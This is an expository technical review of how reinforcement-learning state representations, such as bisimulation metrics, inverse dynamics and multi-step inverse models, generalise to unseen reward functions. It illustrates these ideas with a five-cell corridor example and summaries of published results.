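# Action-focused and state-focused representations in reinforcement learning, and how each generalises to unseen reward functions

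## State representations, reward functions and what it means to generalise

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. Its observations are often large, such as camera images, and much of their content is irrelevant to the decision. A state representation, also called an encoder or an embedding, is a function that maps each observation to a shorter code, which the agent uses to compute its actions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car in a city. The code should include the positions and speeds of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights, but can omit the colour of the buildings.

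The information a representation should hold depends on the reward, but engineers often have to train the encoder before they know the reward. Action-focused methods train the representation to capture how the next state depends on the action. State-focused methods train it to capture which states follow which, over one step or many. These labels are descriptive, and several methods fit both. A representation generalises to an unseen reward function if an agent using it can act well for a reward that was not used to train the encoder.

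### Decision processes and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a given policy, the value function is

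V(s) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ],

the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in state s. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy from then on. The reward here depends on the state that the agent enters, the convention of Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* Q* denotes the action values under the best possible policy. Any policy that always takes an action with the highest Q* is optimal.

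Changing the reward function changes Q*, and often the best policy, but not the transition probabilities. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the problem over a family of decision processes that differ only in their reward function, which comes from a stated set. Moving the walls of a maze changes the transitions, so it tests a different kind of generalisation. For this reason, *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests new tasks and new maze layouts in separate experiments.

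Most experiments on this question have the two phases described in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024). In the first, the agent acts without access to any reward and logs what happens, and the encoder trains on that log. In the second, the agent uses the encoder to learn from a reward. Touati and colleagues log transitions of the form (s, a, s′) and reuse fixed logs from several exploration methods, so that they don't mistake poor exploration for a poor representation. Some encoders need a reward in the first phase, so experiments test their generalisation with a different reward in the second.

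### A corridor with a light

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Five cells stand in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. At each step the agent moves left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it in place. A light flips between red and green at every step whatever the agent does, which makes it an uncontrollable feature. A state is a cell together with a colour, so there are ten states. Three reward functions apply to this corridor:

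- the cell-5 reward pays 1 whenever a step ends in cell 5
- the cell-3 reward pays 1 whenever a step ends in cell 3
- the light reward pays +1 when a step ends in cell 5 on green and −1 when it ends there on red.

The table gives Q* for an agent in cell 5, with γ = 0.9. Each entry shows the value of moving left, then the value of moving right, which leaves the agent in cell 5.

| State | Cell-5 reward | Cell-3 reward | Light reward |
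|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5, green | 9.00 / 10.00 | 4.74 / 4.26 | 4.74 / 3.74 |
| Cell 5, red | 9.00 / 10.00 | 4.74 / 4.26 | 3.36 / 5.26 |

The first two rewards give identical rows, so the agent can ignore the light. Under the light reward, the best action depends on the light's colour. On green the agent should leave, because the light is about to turn red and the agent would lose 1 by staying. It steps into cell 4 and steps back as the light turns green, collecting 1 every second step. On red it should stay, because the next colour is green.

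Now suppose the agent sees only its cell. Whatever policy it follows, random or not, its chance of being in cell 5 at any later step is the same whether the light started green or red. But the light's colour at that step is opposite in the two cases, so the expected reward is too. For example, moving back and forth between cells 4 and 5 earns 4.74 when the agent starts in cell 5 on green, which is the best possible, but −4.74 when it starts there on red. If the two starting colours are equally likely, every policy that can't see the light averages zero, while a policy that sees it can average 5 from cell 5.

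### Aliasing and sufficiency

An encoder aliases two states when it gives them the same code. The cell-only code aliases each green state with the red state in the same cell. *Breaking Habits* (2025) also treats a representation as a choice of which state variables to retain. In its example, a code that keeps only the agent's location aliases all states that share a location.

A method's objective determines which states it aliases. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) describes two states in which the agent is at the same spot beside a door, but the door is locked in one and open in the other. The same action sequences reach both states, so a representation based on how the agent can arrive at a state merges them. The open door gives the agent more control over what happens next, so a representation based on what the agent can do from a state distinguishes them.

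Aliasing two states does harm only if they need to be treated differently. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise for a given set of reward functions. A code is π\*-sufficient for the set if, for every reward in it, any two states with the same code have the same optimal policy. It is Q\*-sufficient if, for every reward in the set, any two such states have the same Q\* for every action. Q\*-sufficiency implies π\*-sufficiency, but not the other way round. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) calls a Q\*-sufficient code a "Q\*-irrelevance abstraction".

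In the corridor, the cell-only code is Q\*-sufficient for the cell-5 and cell-3 rewards together. Adding the light reward to the set makes the code fail even the weaker test, because the best action in cell 5 then depends on the colour. A code is therefore sufficient only relative to a set of rewards, and adding a reward to the set never makes the requirement easier to meet.

π\*-sufficiency may look like enough, because the agent only has to act well. The trouble comes in learning. Under the cell-5 reward, moving right is optimal in all ten states, so even a constant code, which merges everything, is π\*-sufficient. It is far from Q\*-sufficient, as moving right is worth 7.29 in cell 1 and 10 in cell 5. Consider Q-learning, an algorithm that nudges each estimate of Q towards the reward it just saw plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. With a constant code, both actions lead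 to the same code, so only the immediate reward can separate them. Here that is good luck: moves to the right sometimes pay and moves to the left never do.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, constructed a case where a representation can express the best policy but the learner still misses it. The four states have two variables, X and Y, and the agent chooses between a solid and a dashed arrow. From either state with X = 0, the solid arrow gives no reward and leads to a state worth 3, while the dashed arrow gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 1. From X = 1, both arrows end the episode. One optimal policy ignores Y, taking the solid arrow at X = 0 and the dashed one at X = 1. But a representation that drops Y merges the state worth 3 with the state worth 1, so both arrows from X = 0 seem to lead to the same place. The learner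 then takes the dashed arrow for its immediate reward and finishes with 2 instead of 3.

Walsh, Li and Littman restate the general theorems in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Q-learning on a code that preserves Q\* converges to a policy that is optimal in the original process. On a code that preserves only the best action, it can converge to a suboptimal policy. If the code also preserves the best action's value, Q-learning may never converge while the agent's behaviour keeps changing, but its greedy policy is still optimal. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly without estimating values, may still work on codes that preserve only the best action. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) points out that planning by exact dynamic programming on these codes can also lose the optimal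 policy.

Q\*-sufficiency is therefore the safer standard, but Rakelly and colleagues stress that although it guarantees that Q-learning converges, it does not limit how much experience this takes. A representation that keeps every detail of the state is trivially sufficient but may be slow to learn from.

### What the training loss uses

Nobody can directly check whether a representation is sufficient for an unseen reward, but an engineer can check how the encoder was trained. Three questions about the loss distinguish most methods.

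A loss may train the encoder to help predict the next state from the current state and action, or from the current state alone. Without actions, an encoder can train on material such as plain video, but Rakelly and colleagues prove that its representation can then lack information that some rewards depend on. Using actions does not guarantee that the representation keeps this information either. In their example of a car at a stoplight, the driver does not control the light's colour, so a representation trained only to recover the driver's actions may omit it.

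Methods for learning state representations differ in whether their loss uses a reward. Bisimulation uses one, grouping states by the rewards their actions yield and the states those actions lead to. Other methods use no reward. Di Ventura and colleagues call a third group pseudo reward-free. In these methods, the agent trains on randomly generated rewards that carry no information about later tasks, in the hope that a varied enough sample will cover the real rewards.

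A prediction of future states depends on the policy that chooses the actions. An agent that always moves right from cell 3 will spend nearly all its time in cell 5, whereas one that tosses a coin will see cells 1 and 5 equally often. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, compare a method that learns such predictions for policies it is still improving with a variant that learns them for the fixed policy that collected the data. In the first method, the representation and the policy depend on each other, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the method's unclear convergence to this. According to *ABI* (2026), most methods for acting on a new reward without further training learn a policy alongside the representation. Rudolph and colleagues avoid the issue by averaging over all actions, so their measure of similarity between states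 does not depend on a particular policy.

### Dense rewards in training and dense rewards afterwards

A reward is dense if it is informative at most states and sparse if it is zero almost everywhere. The cell-5 reward is sparse. A reward equal to minus the agent's distance from cell 5 would be dense and would lead the agent to the same place. Whether a method needs a dense reward to train its encoder is separate from whether it can handle a dense reward later, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

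Bisimulation needs an informative reward during training. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that if the training reward is always zero, the objective gives every state the same representation. An agent whose logged data never included cell 5 would see only zero rewards in training. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses this collapse by comparing predicted rewards instead of observed ones.

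Goal-conditioned methods learn how to reach any given state without any reward from the environment. However, Touati and colleagues note that methods built around goal states cannot handle dense rewards. These methods also fail on the sparse light reward. If the goal is "cell 5 on green", staying in cell 5 is as good as leaving and coming back, because both put the agent there on every green. Only the penalty for red distinguishes the two, and the goal leaves it out. Successor features, which predict the discounted sum of a state's features, also train without rewards, and they can handle dense rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

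### Three ways to reuse a representation

Once the reward appears, the agent can use the code in three ways, and they differ in how much work remains.

The most common test is to freeze the encoder and train a new policy on top of it. Rakelly and colleagues trained each encoder on 50,000 transitions from a uniformly random policy, froze it, and then ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the code as its input. This test is strict because training on the new reward cannot change the code. With the cell-only code, no amount of training would raise the light reward above its average of zero. Many systems are tested more leniently. One of the agents in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, starts from the pretrained image encoder and keeps training it on the new task. A good score there is weaker evidence of what the code originally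 held, since the agent may have recovered missing details during that training.

Planning adapts to a new task by searching for actions, without retraining the networks. Sobal and colleagues train an encoder and a predictor that computes the next code from the current code and an action. To reach a goal, their planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted codes stay closest to the goal's code, carries out the start of it and plans again. A new task changes only the cost that the planner minimises, so flipping the sign of the cost makes the agent avoid a state it would otherwise seek. However, the planner must keep searching throughout the episode, and it cannot respond to anything the code omits.

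In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent must act well as soon as the reward is specified. Touati and colleagues allow only elementary computation at that point, with no further planning or learning. The reward may be given as an explicit function or as a small set of states with their rewards, and they call the second case few-shot. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a linear regression on a few labelled transitions gives a task vector that selects a policy the agent learned in advance. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that compressing a reward function into a short vector loses information.

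Researchers define "zero-shot" slightly differently. Zheng and colleagues use it to mean adapting without updating the networks, whether or not the resulting behaviour is optimal, and are willing to fine-tune the policy afterwards. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude fine-tuning and planning because both produce policies that the representation did not already encode. Their strictest standard, instant extraction, requires that the computation needed to obtain the policy does not grow with the number of stored behaviours. A method that searches through its stored policies fails this standard, though many researchers would still call it zero-shot.

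Touati and colleagues observe that zero-shot reinforcement learning would be easy if practicality didn't matter, because one could list every possible reward function up to some precision and learn the best policy for each. The main constraint is storing all those policies. Even the ten-state corridor has 1,024 reward functions that assign either 0 or 1 to each state. A usable method has to exploit what the policies share. For example, a route from one place to another is also part of many longer routes.

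## Bisimulation: grouping states by reward and by where each action leads

Checking whether a code is Q\*-sufficient requires Q\*, which is unknown until the task is solved. Bisimulation is a stricter test that doesn't require Q\*. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads from both to equivalent states. The idea comes from concurrency theory, the study of processes that run at the same time, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2003.

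### The bisimulation relation

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, restate the definition. Write R(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s. A grouping of states into classes is a bisimulation relation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy both of these conditions for every action a:

- R(s, a) = R(t, a)
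- for every class C, the probability of landing in C is the same from s as from t.

Putting each state in its own class always satisfies both conditions. The useful grouping is the coarsest one that satisfies them, which Givan and colleagues find by starting with all states in one class and splitting classes until both conditions hold.

Bisimulation papers usually attach the reward to the state in which a step begins. In the corridor, the cell-5 reward is then 1 for every step that begins in cell 5, so each reward comes one step later than before and the best policies do not change. The procedure starts with all ten states in one class. The reward separates cell 5 from the rest. Cell 4 splits off next, because moving right from it leads to cell 5's class and moving right from cells 1 to 3 does not. Cell 3 then separates from cells 1 and 2 for the same reason, and finally cells 1 and 2 separate.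 Red and green states in the same cell never separate, because they have the same reward and lead to the same neighbours, so the result is the cell-only code.

However, the relation is sensitive to tiny differences. If the reward in cell 5 were 1.001 on green and 1 on red, the light's colour would split every class, giving ten classes, although the difference hardly matters to any agent. Estimated rewards and probabilities almost never match exactly, so Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states.

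### The bisimulation metric

The distance d between two states adds the difference in reward to the discounted distance between the places the action leads to, and takes the action for which the sum is largest:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ) ].

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions. It is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability p from state x to state y counts as p × d(x, y). Suppose an action leads to cell 4 for certain from one state, but from another it leads to cell 4 with probability 0.8 and to cell 5 with probability 0.2. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 0.2 from cell 4 to cell 5, so W = 0.2 × d(4, 5). When both outcomes are certain, W is the distance between the two next states.

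Since d appears on both sides, we compute it by starting with zero everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the distance between them is zero. Ferns and colleagues also weight the two terms, suggesting 1 − γ for the reward and γ for the transitions, which would make every distance in the corridor a tenth as large. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) uses the form above.

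In the corridor with γ = 0.9, cells 4 and 5 differ by 1 in reward. Moving right takes the agent to cell 5 from either cell, while moving left takes it to cells 3 and 4 respectively. Moving left gives the larger sum, so d(4, 5) = 1 + 0.9 d(3, 4). Cells 3 and 4 earn the same reward, and moving right from them leads back to the pair 4 and 5, so d(3, 4) = 0.9 d(4, 5). Solving these gives d(4, 5) = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. The table lists the distances beside the gaps in V\*, the value under the best policy.

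| Pair of states | Gap in V\* | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 5.26 |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 0.90 | 4.74 |
| Cells 2 and 3 | 0.81 | 4.26 |
| Cells 1 and 2 | 0.73 | 3.84 |
| Same cell, red and green | 0 | 0 |

The distance is never smaller than the gap in value, and Ferns and colleagues prove that this holds in any finite process. Their proof uses an equivalent definition of W. Take all the functions on states whose values at any two states differ by no more than the distance between them. W is the largest difference that any such function can show between its averages under the two distributions. Now let V_n be the best return over n steps and d_n the distance after n rounds of the computation, both starting at zero. Suppose V_n(s) and V_n(t) never differ by more than d_n(s, t). Then V_n is one of the functions just described, so after any action its averages differ by at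 most W. Adding the reward gap, the value of that action over n + 1 steps differs between s and t by at most the bracket in the definition of d. The best values can't differ by more than the worst single action does, so the bound also holds for n + 1, and in the limit

|V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The same bound holds for Q\*, because the argument applies to each action separately. A code that merges only states at distance zero is therefore Q\*-sufficient for the reward used to define the distance.

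The bound can be very loose. Cells 4 and 5 differ by 1 in value but by 5.26 in distance, because the distance is based on the sequence of actions that separates them most, which alternates left and right. Two agents that start in these cells and follow this sequence differ by 1 in reward at every second step, but no reward-seeking agent would follow it. The looseness matters when merging states that are close but not equivalent. Tao and colleagues show that if every state lies within σ of the state that represents it, optimal values in the merged process are off by at most σ/(1 − γ), half the earlier bound. Merging cells 4 and 5 would give a limit of about 53, although no value in the process exceeds 10.

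### Distances under a single policy

Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls the maximum over actions pessimistic. He gives an example of two states with the same optimal value, 10K for a reward size K, where the best action is a in one and b in the other. The metric compares a with a and b with b, so it puts the two states 10K apart. If an agent never takes the action that makes two states look different, Castro argues, that action should not count. His on-policy metric averages over the actions of a given policy π:

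d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W( P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t) ),

where R^π and P^π are the expected reward and the next-state distribution under π. It bounds the difference in value under π, not under the best policy.

For an agent that always moves right in the corridor, the on-policy distances between neighbouring cells are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, the same as the gaps in V\*. For one that always moves left, cell 5 is at distance 1 from the other cells, and cells 1 to 4 are at distance zero from one another because the agent earns nothing from any of them. Those four cells are equivalent under its policy, but the agent needs to tell them apart to learn the value of moving right, which ranges from 6.56 in cell 1 to 9 in cell 4.

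Castro also trained a neural network to approximate the metric. The network takes the codes of two states and outputs a distance. Its target is the reward difference plus γ times an older copy's estimate of the distance between the two next states. This avoids the transport problem when transitions are deterministic. For the original metric, the target is the larger of this sum and the older copy's estimate for the two current states, so that estimates can only rise towards the maximum over actions. The loss fits a distance between existing codes.

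### Training an encoder on the distance

To turn the metric into a representation, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train the encoder so that the distance between two codes is itself the bisimulation distance. Their method is Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). For two logged transitions i and j with codes z_i and z_j, it minimises

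( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂( P̂(· | z_i, a_i), P̂(· | z_j, a_j) ) )²,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences and P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next code as a normal distribution. For normal distributions, W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, has a closed formula that needs only the means and spreads. In the W₂ term the codes act as constants, so training moves z_i and z_j towards the target and not the other way round.

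At each step the agent acts, stores the transition, and draws a batch from its log. It pairs the batch with a shuffled copy, then updates the policy, the encoder and the model in turn. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that if the policy keeps improving, the distance converges to the on-policy metric of an optimal policy. The practical algorithm departs from the definition by assuming normal distributions and comparing the two states under whichever actions were logged for them. It also uses errors in the agent's value estimates to adjust the encoder, so the reward affects the representation through those estimates as well as through the distance.

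The DBC experiments used simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background, and highway driving in a simulator. DBC was much more robust to such distractions than methods that reconstruct the image or contrast pairs of images. These tests vary what the agent sees while it learns the task's own reward, so they don't measure whether the representation would work for a different reward.

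Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, wanted a distance that an agent could learn from samples in any process, without assuming certain or normally distributed transitions. Computing the exact metric for n states takes time that grows roughly as n⁵, and estimates of it from sampled transitions are generally biased. MICo keeps the on-policy reward difference but replaces the cheapest transport plan with chance: draw one next state from each of the two distributions independently, and average the distance between them. The agent can then update its estimate U from any pair of transitions (x, r, x′) and (y, r̃, y′) by moving

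U(x, y) towards |r − r̃| + γ U(x′, y′).

This is ordinary value learning in a process whose states are pairs of states, so standard convergence results apply when the reward depends only on the state. U still bounds the difference in value under the policy. But a state can be at a positive distance from itself, because two independent draws from the same state may lead to different next states. Adding the MICo loss improved a range of agents on Atari games. It also improved both DBC and soft actor-critic, which DBC builds on, in simulated control tasks.

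Later systems also use the loss in planning. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains an on-policy bisimulation encoder on top of a model that predicts future codes, so that the planner can ignore irrelevant visual detail.

### Sparse rewards and collapse

Every difference between states in these methods comes from a difference in reward, so a reward of zero everywhere collapses the code. With little reward, the distances between states shrink towards zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) proved an upper bound on these distances in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*. As quoted in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, the bound is the largest difference in expected reward between any two states, divided by 1 − γ. If rewards differ by at most 0.01 and γ = 0.9, no two codes can be more than 0.1 apart.

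Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong checked whether this happens in practice, along with the opposite failure, in which the embedding explodes. They modified standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, by making rewards rarer and adding distractions. DBC struggled when rewards were sparse, and it made no progress in one task with both sparse rewards and distractions. Their version of DBC adds intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself, and changes the metric learning to prevent explosion. It solved the pole task with distractors, where soft actor-critic alone failed.

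Collapse is harder to escape with a fixed log, because the agent cannot try actions missing from it. Castro proves that his sampling procedure reaches the true metric if every pair of transitions that share an action has some chance of being drawn. An always-left log of the corridor contains no rightward moves, so even the original metric, computed from that log, puts cells 1 to 4 at distance zero. An agent that is still exploring may eventually try moving right and correct the error.

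*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward term of the on-policy metric. It starts from two states in which the policy chooses a₁ or a₂ with equal probability. In one state, a₁ gives a reward of 1 and a₂ gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Both states have an average reward of 0.5, and the on-policy metric merges them even though they call for different actions. The new reward term draws an action independently for each state and averages the absolute difference between the two rewards, which gives 0.5 here instead of 0. However, it also gives 0.5 when either state is compared with itself, so the 0.5 comes from the policy's randomness, not from a difference between the states. The method also encodes state-action pairs and lets the relative weight of rewards and next states change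 during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added the new metric to MICo and a related method, SimSR, and report a significant improvement on nine control tasks and three robot-arm tasks.

*Task-Aware Exploration* handles zero rewards by having its reward predictor output a normal distribution with a minimum spread. The metric compares samples from these distributions, which almost always differ, so distances stay above zero even where the agent has found no reward. The predictor also trains on the sum of the next several rewards, so a state a few steps before a reward can already look different from one far away. If the reward is zero everywhere, though, a well-trained predictor gives the same distribution for every state, and every pair of states ends up the same expected distance apart. The states don't collapse to a point, but the distances contain no information about which state is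 which. The method uses these distances to give the agent a bonus for exploring, and it works best on tasks where rewards exist but are rare.

### When the reward changes

Suppose an engineer trains a bisimulation encoder on the cell-5 reward, freezes it, and then switches to the light reward. The encoder merged red and green states because the distance between them was zero under the cell-5 reward. Under the light reward, the red and green states of cell 5 differ by 2 in reward at every step for as long as the agent stays, so their distance is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The frozen code doesn't distinguish these states, so the agent can do no better than the average of zero earned by every policy that ignores the light.

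*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* concludes that bisimulation suits a known reward but is less suitable for pretraining when the task may change. It also found that, in a maze with added noise, DBC encoders do not reach the coarsest grouping. They keep noise that is correlated over time, because the next-code model favours predictability. A light that flips at every step is perfectly predictable, so a trained DBC encoder might well retain the colour. However, the bisimulation part of the loss would not make it do so, and an engineer could not rely on it.

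If the transitions stay fixed, a bisimulation relation remains valid for any new reward that is constant within each class for every action. The old grouping still meets the reward condition, and the transition condition doesn't involve the reward. The old code is therefore Q\*-sufficient for the new reward as well. For example, the code from the cell-5 reward works for every reward that depends only on the cell, including the cell-3 reward. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise state that a compressed state space transfers to a new task only if that task preserves its equivalences.

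The choice of training reward therefore matters. An encoder trained exactly on the light reward would keep all ten states apart, so it would also serve the cell-5 reward, but not the other way round. Training on a more informative reward supports more later tasks but gives less compression. The guarantee also depends on comparing every action, which the on-policy losses do not do. For example, the always-left code merges cells 1 to 4, so it would be useless for the cell-3 reward, even though that reward depends only on the cell.

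Tao and colleagues ask a related question: how much does an agent lose by keeping its old policy in a new process? Their metric compares a state in one process with a state in another:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + γ W( P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | t, a) ) ].

The same argument as before shows that d bounds the difference between the optimal values of s in the old process and t in the new one. If only the reward changes and the old policy was optimal, the loss from keeping it is at most

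2 × (largest change in reward) / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, that is 200 times the largest change. If the cell-3 reward replaces the cell-5 reward and the agent keeps moving right, it loses at most 4.74, in cell 4, but the bound allows 200. Since no policy can lose more than 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula is informative only if every reward changes by less than 0.05. Tao and colleagues tested their general bound on random processes with 20 states, running 100 experiments at each of nine discount factors. The bound always held, while an earlier measure of similarity between processes sometimes fell below the real loss. The bound covers small adjustments to a reward, but not an agent that keeps the encoder and learns a new policy, which can do much better.

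In *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020) tested that case by comparing two kinds of representation. A reward-predictive representation keeps enough information to predict the expected rewards that follow any sequence of actions, which is close to what bisimulation requires. A reward-maximising representation only has to support a good policy in the training task. In their three-by-three grid, entering the right-hand column gives a reward of 1. The reward-predictive representation keeps the column and drops the row, while a reward-maximising one can merge all nine cells, because moving right is always best. If the reward then moves to a different column and a barrier also moves, the column representation still supports the best policy, but an agent that sees only the single merged state cannot determine which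 way to go.

One experiment scored every way of grouping nine states on a single task, so that the results would not depend on any particular learning algorithm. It then tested the top 5% by reward prediction and the top 5% by reward earned on other tasks. The reward-predictive groupings earned more on average in the column grids, in 100 random processes built around a shared hidden grouping, and in mazes where the rewards and walls moved. In the mazes, which allow no lossless compression, the advantage shrank when the groupings were limited to three classes.

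In another experiment, an agent faced 20 tasks in sequence, each built on one of two hidden groupings, and could store groupings for reuse. When it scored groupings by how well they predicted reward, it needed only the two correct ones to earn the best possible reward. When it scored them by the reward they earned, it needed at least four or five, because a grouping that worked for one task often failed on the next. In all these tests, both transitions and rewards changed, which is harder than changing the reward alone. Lehnert and colleagues make clear, however, that a grouping must suit the later task to be useful, so a code that keeps only columns does not help in a task laid out in rows.

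## Learning from actions without rewards: inverse dynamics and action-bisimulation

A bisimulation encoder collapses without rewards, because only differences in reward separate its states. A log without rewards still records the agent's actions, and an encoder can train on those instead. An inverse dynamics model predicts the action from the state before it and a state after it.

### One-step inverse dynamics

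Each training example is a logged transition (s, a, s′). The encoder ψ turns both states into codes, and a classifier f estimates the probability of each action from the two codes. Training adjusts ψ and f together to minimise

−log f( a | ψ(s), ψ(s′) ).

In the corridor, going from cell 2 to cell 3 reveals that the agent moved right. The light flips whichever way the agent moves, so its colour reveals nothing. Bayes' rule makes this general. For a log collected by a policy π,

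P(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b P(s′ | s, b) π(b | s).

Suppose the state has a controllable part and a part that evolves on its own. The probability of the second part's change appears as a factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. If π also ignores that part, the best possible prediction of the action doesn't depend on it.

The encoder therefore doesn't need to keep information about the light, but the loss alone doesn't make it drop that information, because a code that copies the whole state predicts actions just as well. Rudolph and colleagues penalise the size of the code's entries so that the encoder keeps as little as possible.

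The condition on π matters too. If the logging agent moved right on green and left on red, the colour alone would reveal the action, and the smallest code would keep the colour and drop the cell. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* found that inverse models encode noise when the policy that collected the data responds to it even partially.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) combines the one-step loss with a second loss for predicting the next code. In one test, the images showed a dot that the agent moved and another that wandered at random. The codes varied in only two significant directions, matching the position of the controlled dot. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not rotate it. A decoder trained to redraw the image from the code drew the triangle as a blob averaged over its orientations.

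### The blind spot of one step

One possible code for each cell is its number modulo 3, so cells 1 and 4 get code 1, cells 2 and 5 get code 2, and cell 3 gets code 0. The corridor has ten possible transitions, listed here by the pair of codes the classifier receives.

| Code before, code after | Transitions between cells | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 → 1 | left |
| 1, 2 | 1 → 2 and 4 → 5 | right |
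| 1, 0 | 4 → 3 | left |
| 2, 1 | 2 → 1 and 5 → 4 | left |
| 2, 0 | 2 → 3 | right |
| 2, 2 | 5 → 5 | right |
| 0, 2 | 3 → 2 | left |
| 0, 1 | 3 → 4 | right |

No pair appears with two different actions, so the classifier is always right. However, the code merges cells 1 and 4, and under the cell-3 reward the agent should move right from cell 1 and left from cell 4. Any policy that picks a fixed action for each code earns nothing from at least two of the five starting cells.

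Shrinking the code makes this worse. Neighbouring cells need different codes, and so do cells two apart, because the agent reaches them from the cell between by opposite moves. Any three cells in a row therefore need three different codes, and a code with only three values must repeat them in order. This modulo-3 code is the smallest that predicts every action.

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes the same failure on a ring of six states, where the code merges opposite states. The failure also appeared on a real robot arm that moved at random among nine positions in front of a television and flashing lights, where a one-step inverse model merged the three positions in the middle row. A probe trained to read the arm's true position from the code was right 86.75% of the time.

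*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) gives two more cases. If the image displays the agent's last action, the encoder can read the action from there and ignore everything else. When a robot hand grasps a block, its joint positions before and after a step reveal the action, so the encoder can leave out the block.

Ivashkov and colleagues found a milder version of the block problem. In a block-pushing task, a linear probe recovered the block's orientation from the inverse-dynamics model's codes with an R² of 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The R² was 0.93 for codes from a rival method, SIGReg, which pushes the codes towards a normal distribution. The inverse-dynamics model may still suit planning. The two methods did about equally well on three two-dimensional tasks, including block pushing, and the inverse-dynamics model succeeded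 84% of the time on a three-dimensional cube task, compared with 59% for SIGReg.

### Predicting the first of several actions

A multi-step inverse model receives the codes of two states k steps apart and predicts the first action taken between them. The loss is

−log f( a_t | ψ(s_t), ψ(s_{t+k}), k ),

averaged over values of k from 1 to a maximum K.

Two steps are enough to separate cells 1 and 4. An agent that starts in cell 2 and ends in cell 1 after exactly two steps must have moved left twice, the second time into the wall. If it ends in cell 4, it must have moved right twice. The classifier can't predict the first action unless cells 1 and 4 have different codes. Starting from cell 4 separates cells 2 and 5 in the same way.

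Lamb and colleagues call their version AC-State. It forces the code into a small set of discrete values, and they prove that the smallest code with the lowest loss is exactly the controllable state, as long as four conditions hold:

- the controllable part has finitely many states and changes deterministically
- the agent can get from any of these states to any other within D steps
- the data covers all of these states and actions
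- the policy that collected the data ignores the uncontrollable part.

On the robot arm, the probe's accuracy rose to 99.83%.

Islam and colleagues drop the discrete bottleneck so that the method, now called ACRO, can handle continuous states. They froze its encoder and trained policies from fixed logs with distractions, such as a different video behind every episode, and ACRO outperformed the other encoders they tried. They also explain that retaining noise can do harm because many offline methods update their value estimates much as Q-learning does, and the proofs that these methods converge require each updated estimate to still be a function of the code. They prove that a code of the controllable state meets this requirement, but that a finer code that also includes noise can fail to.

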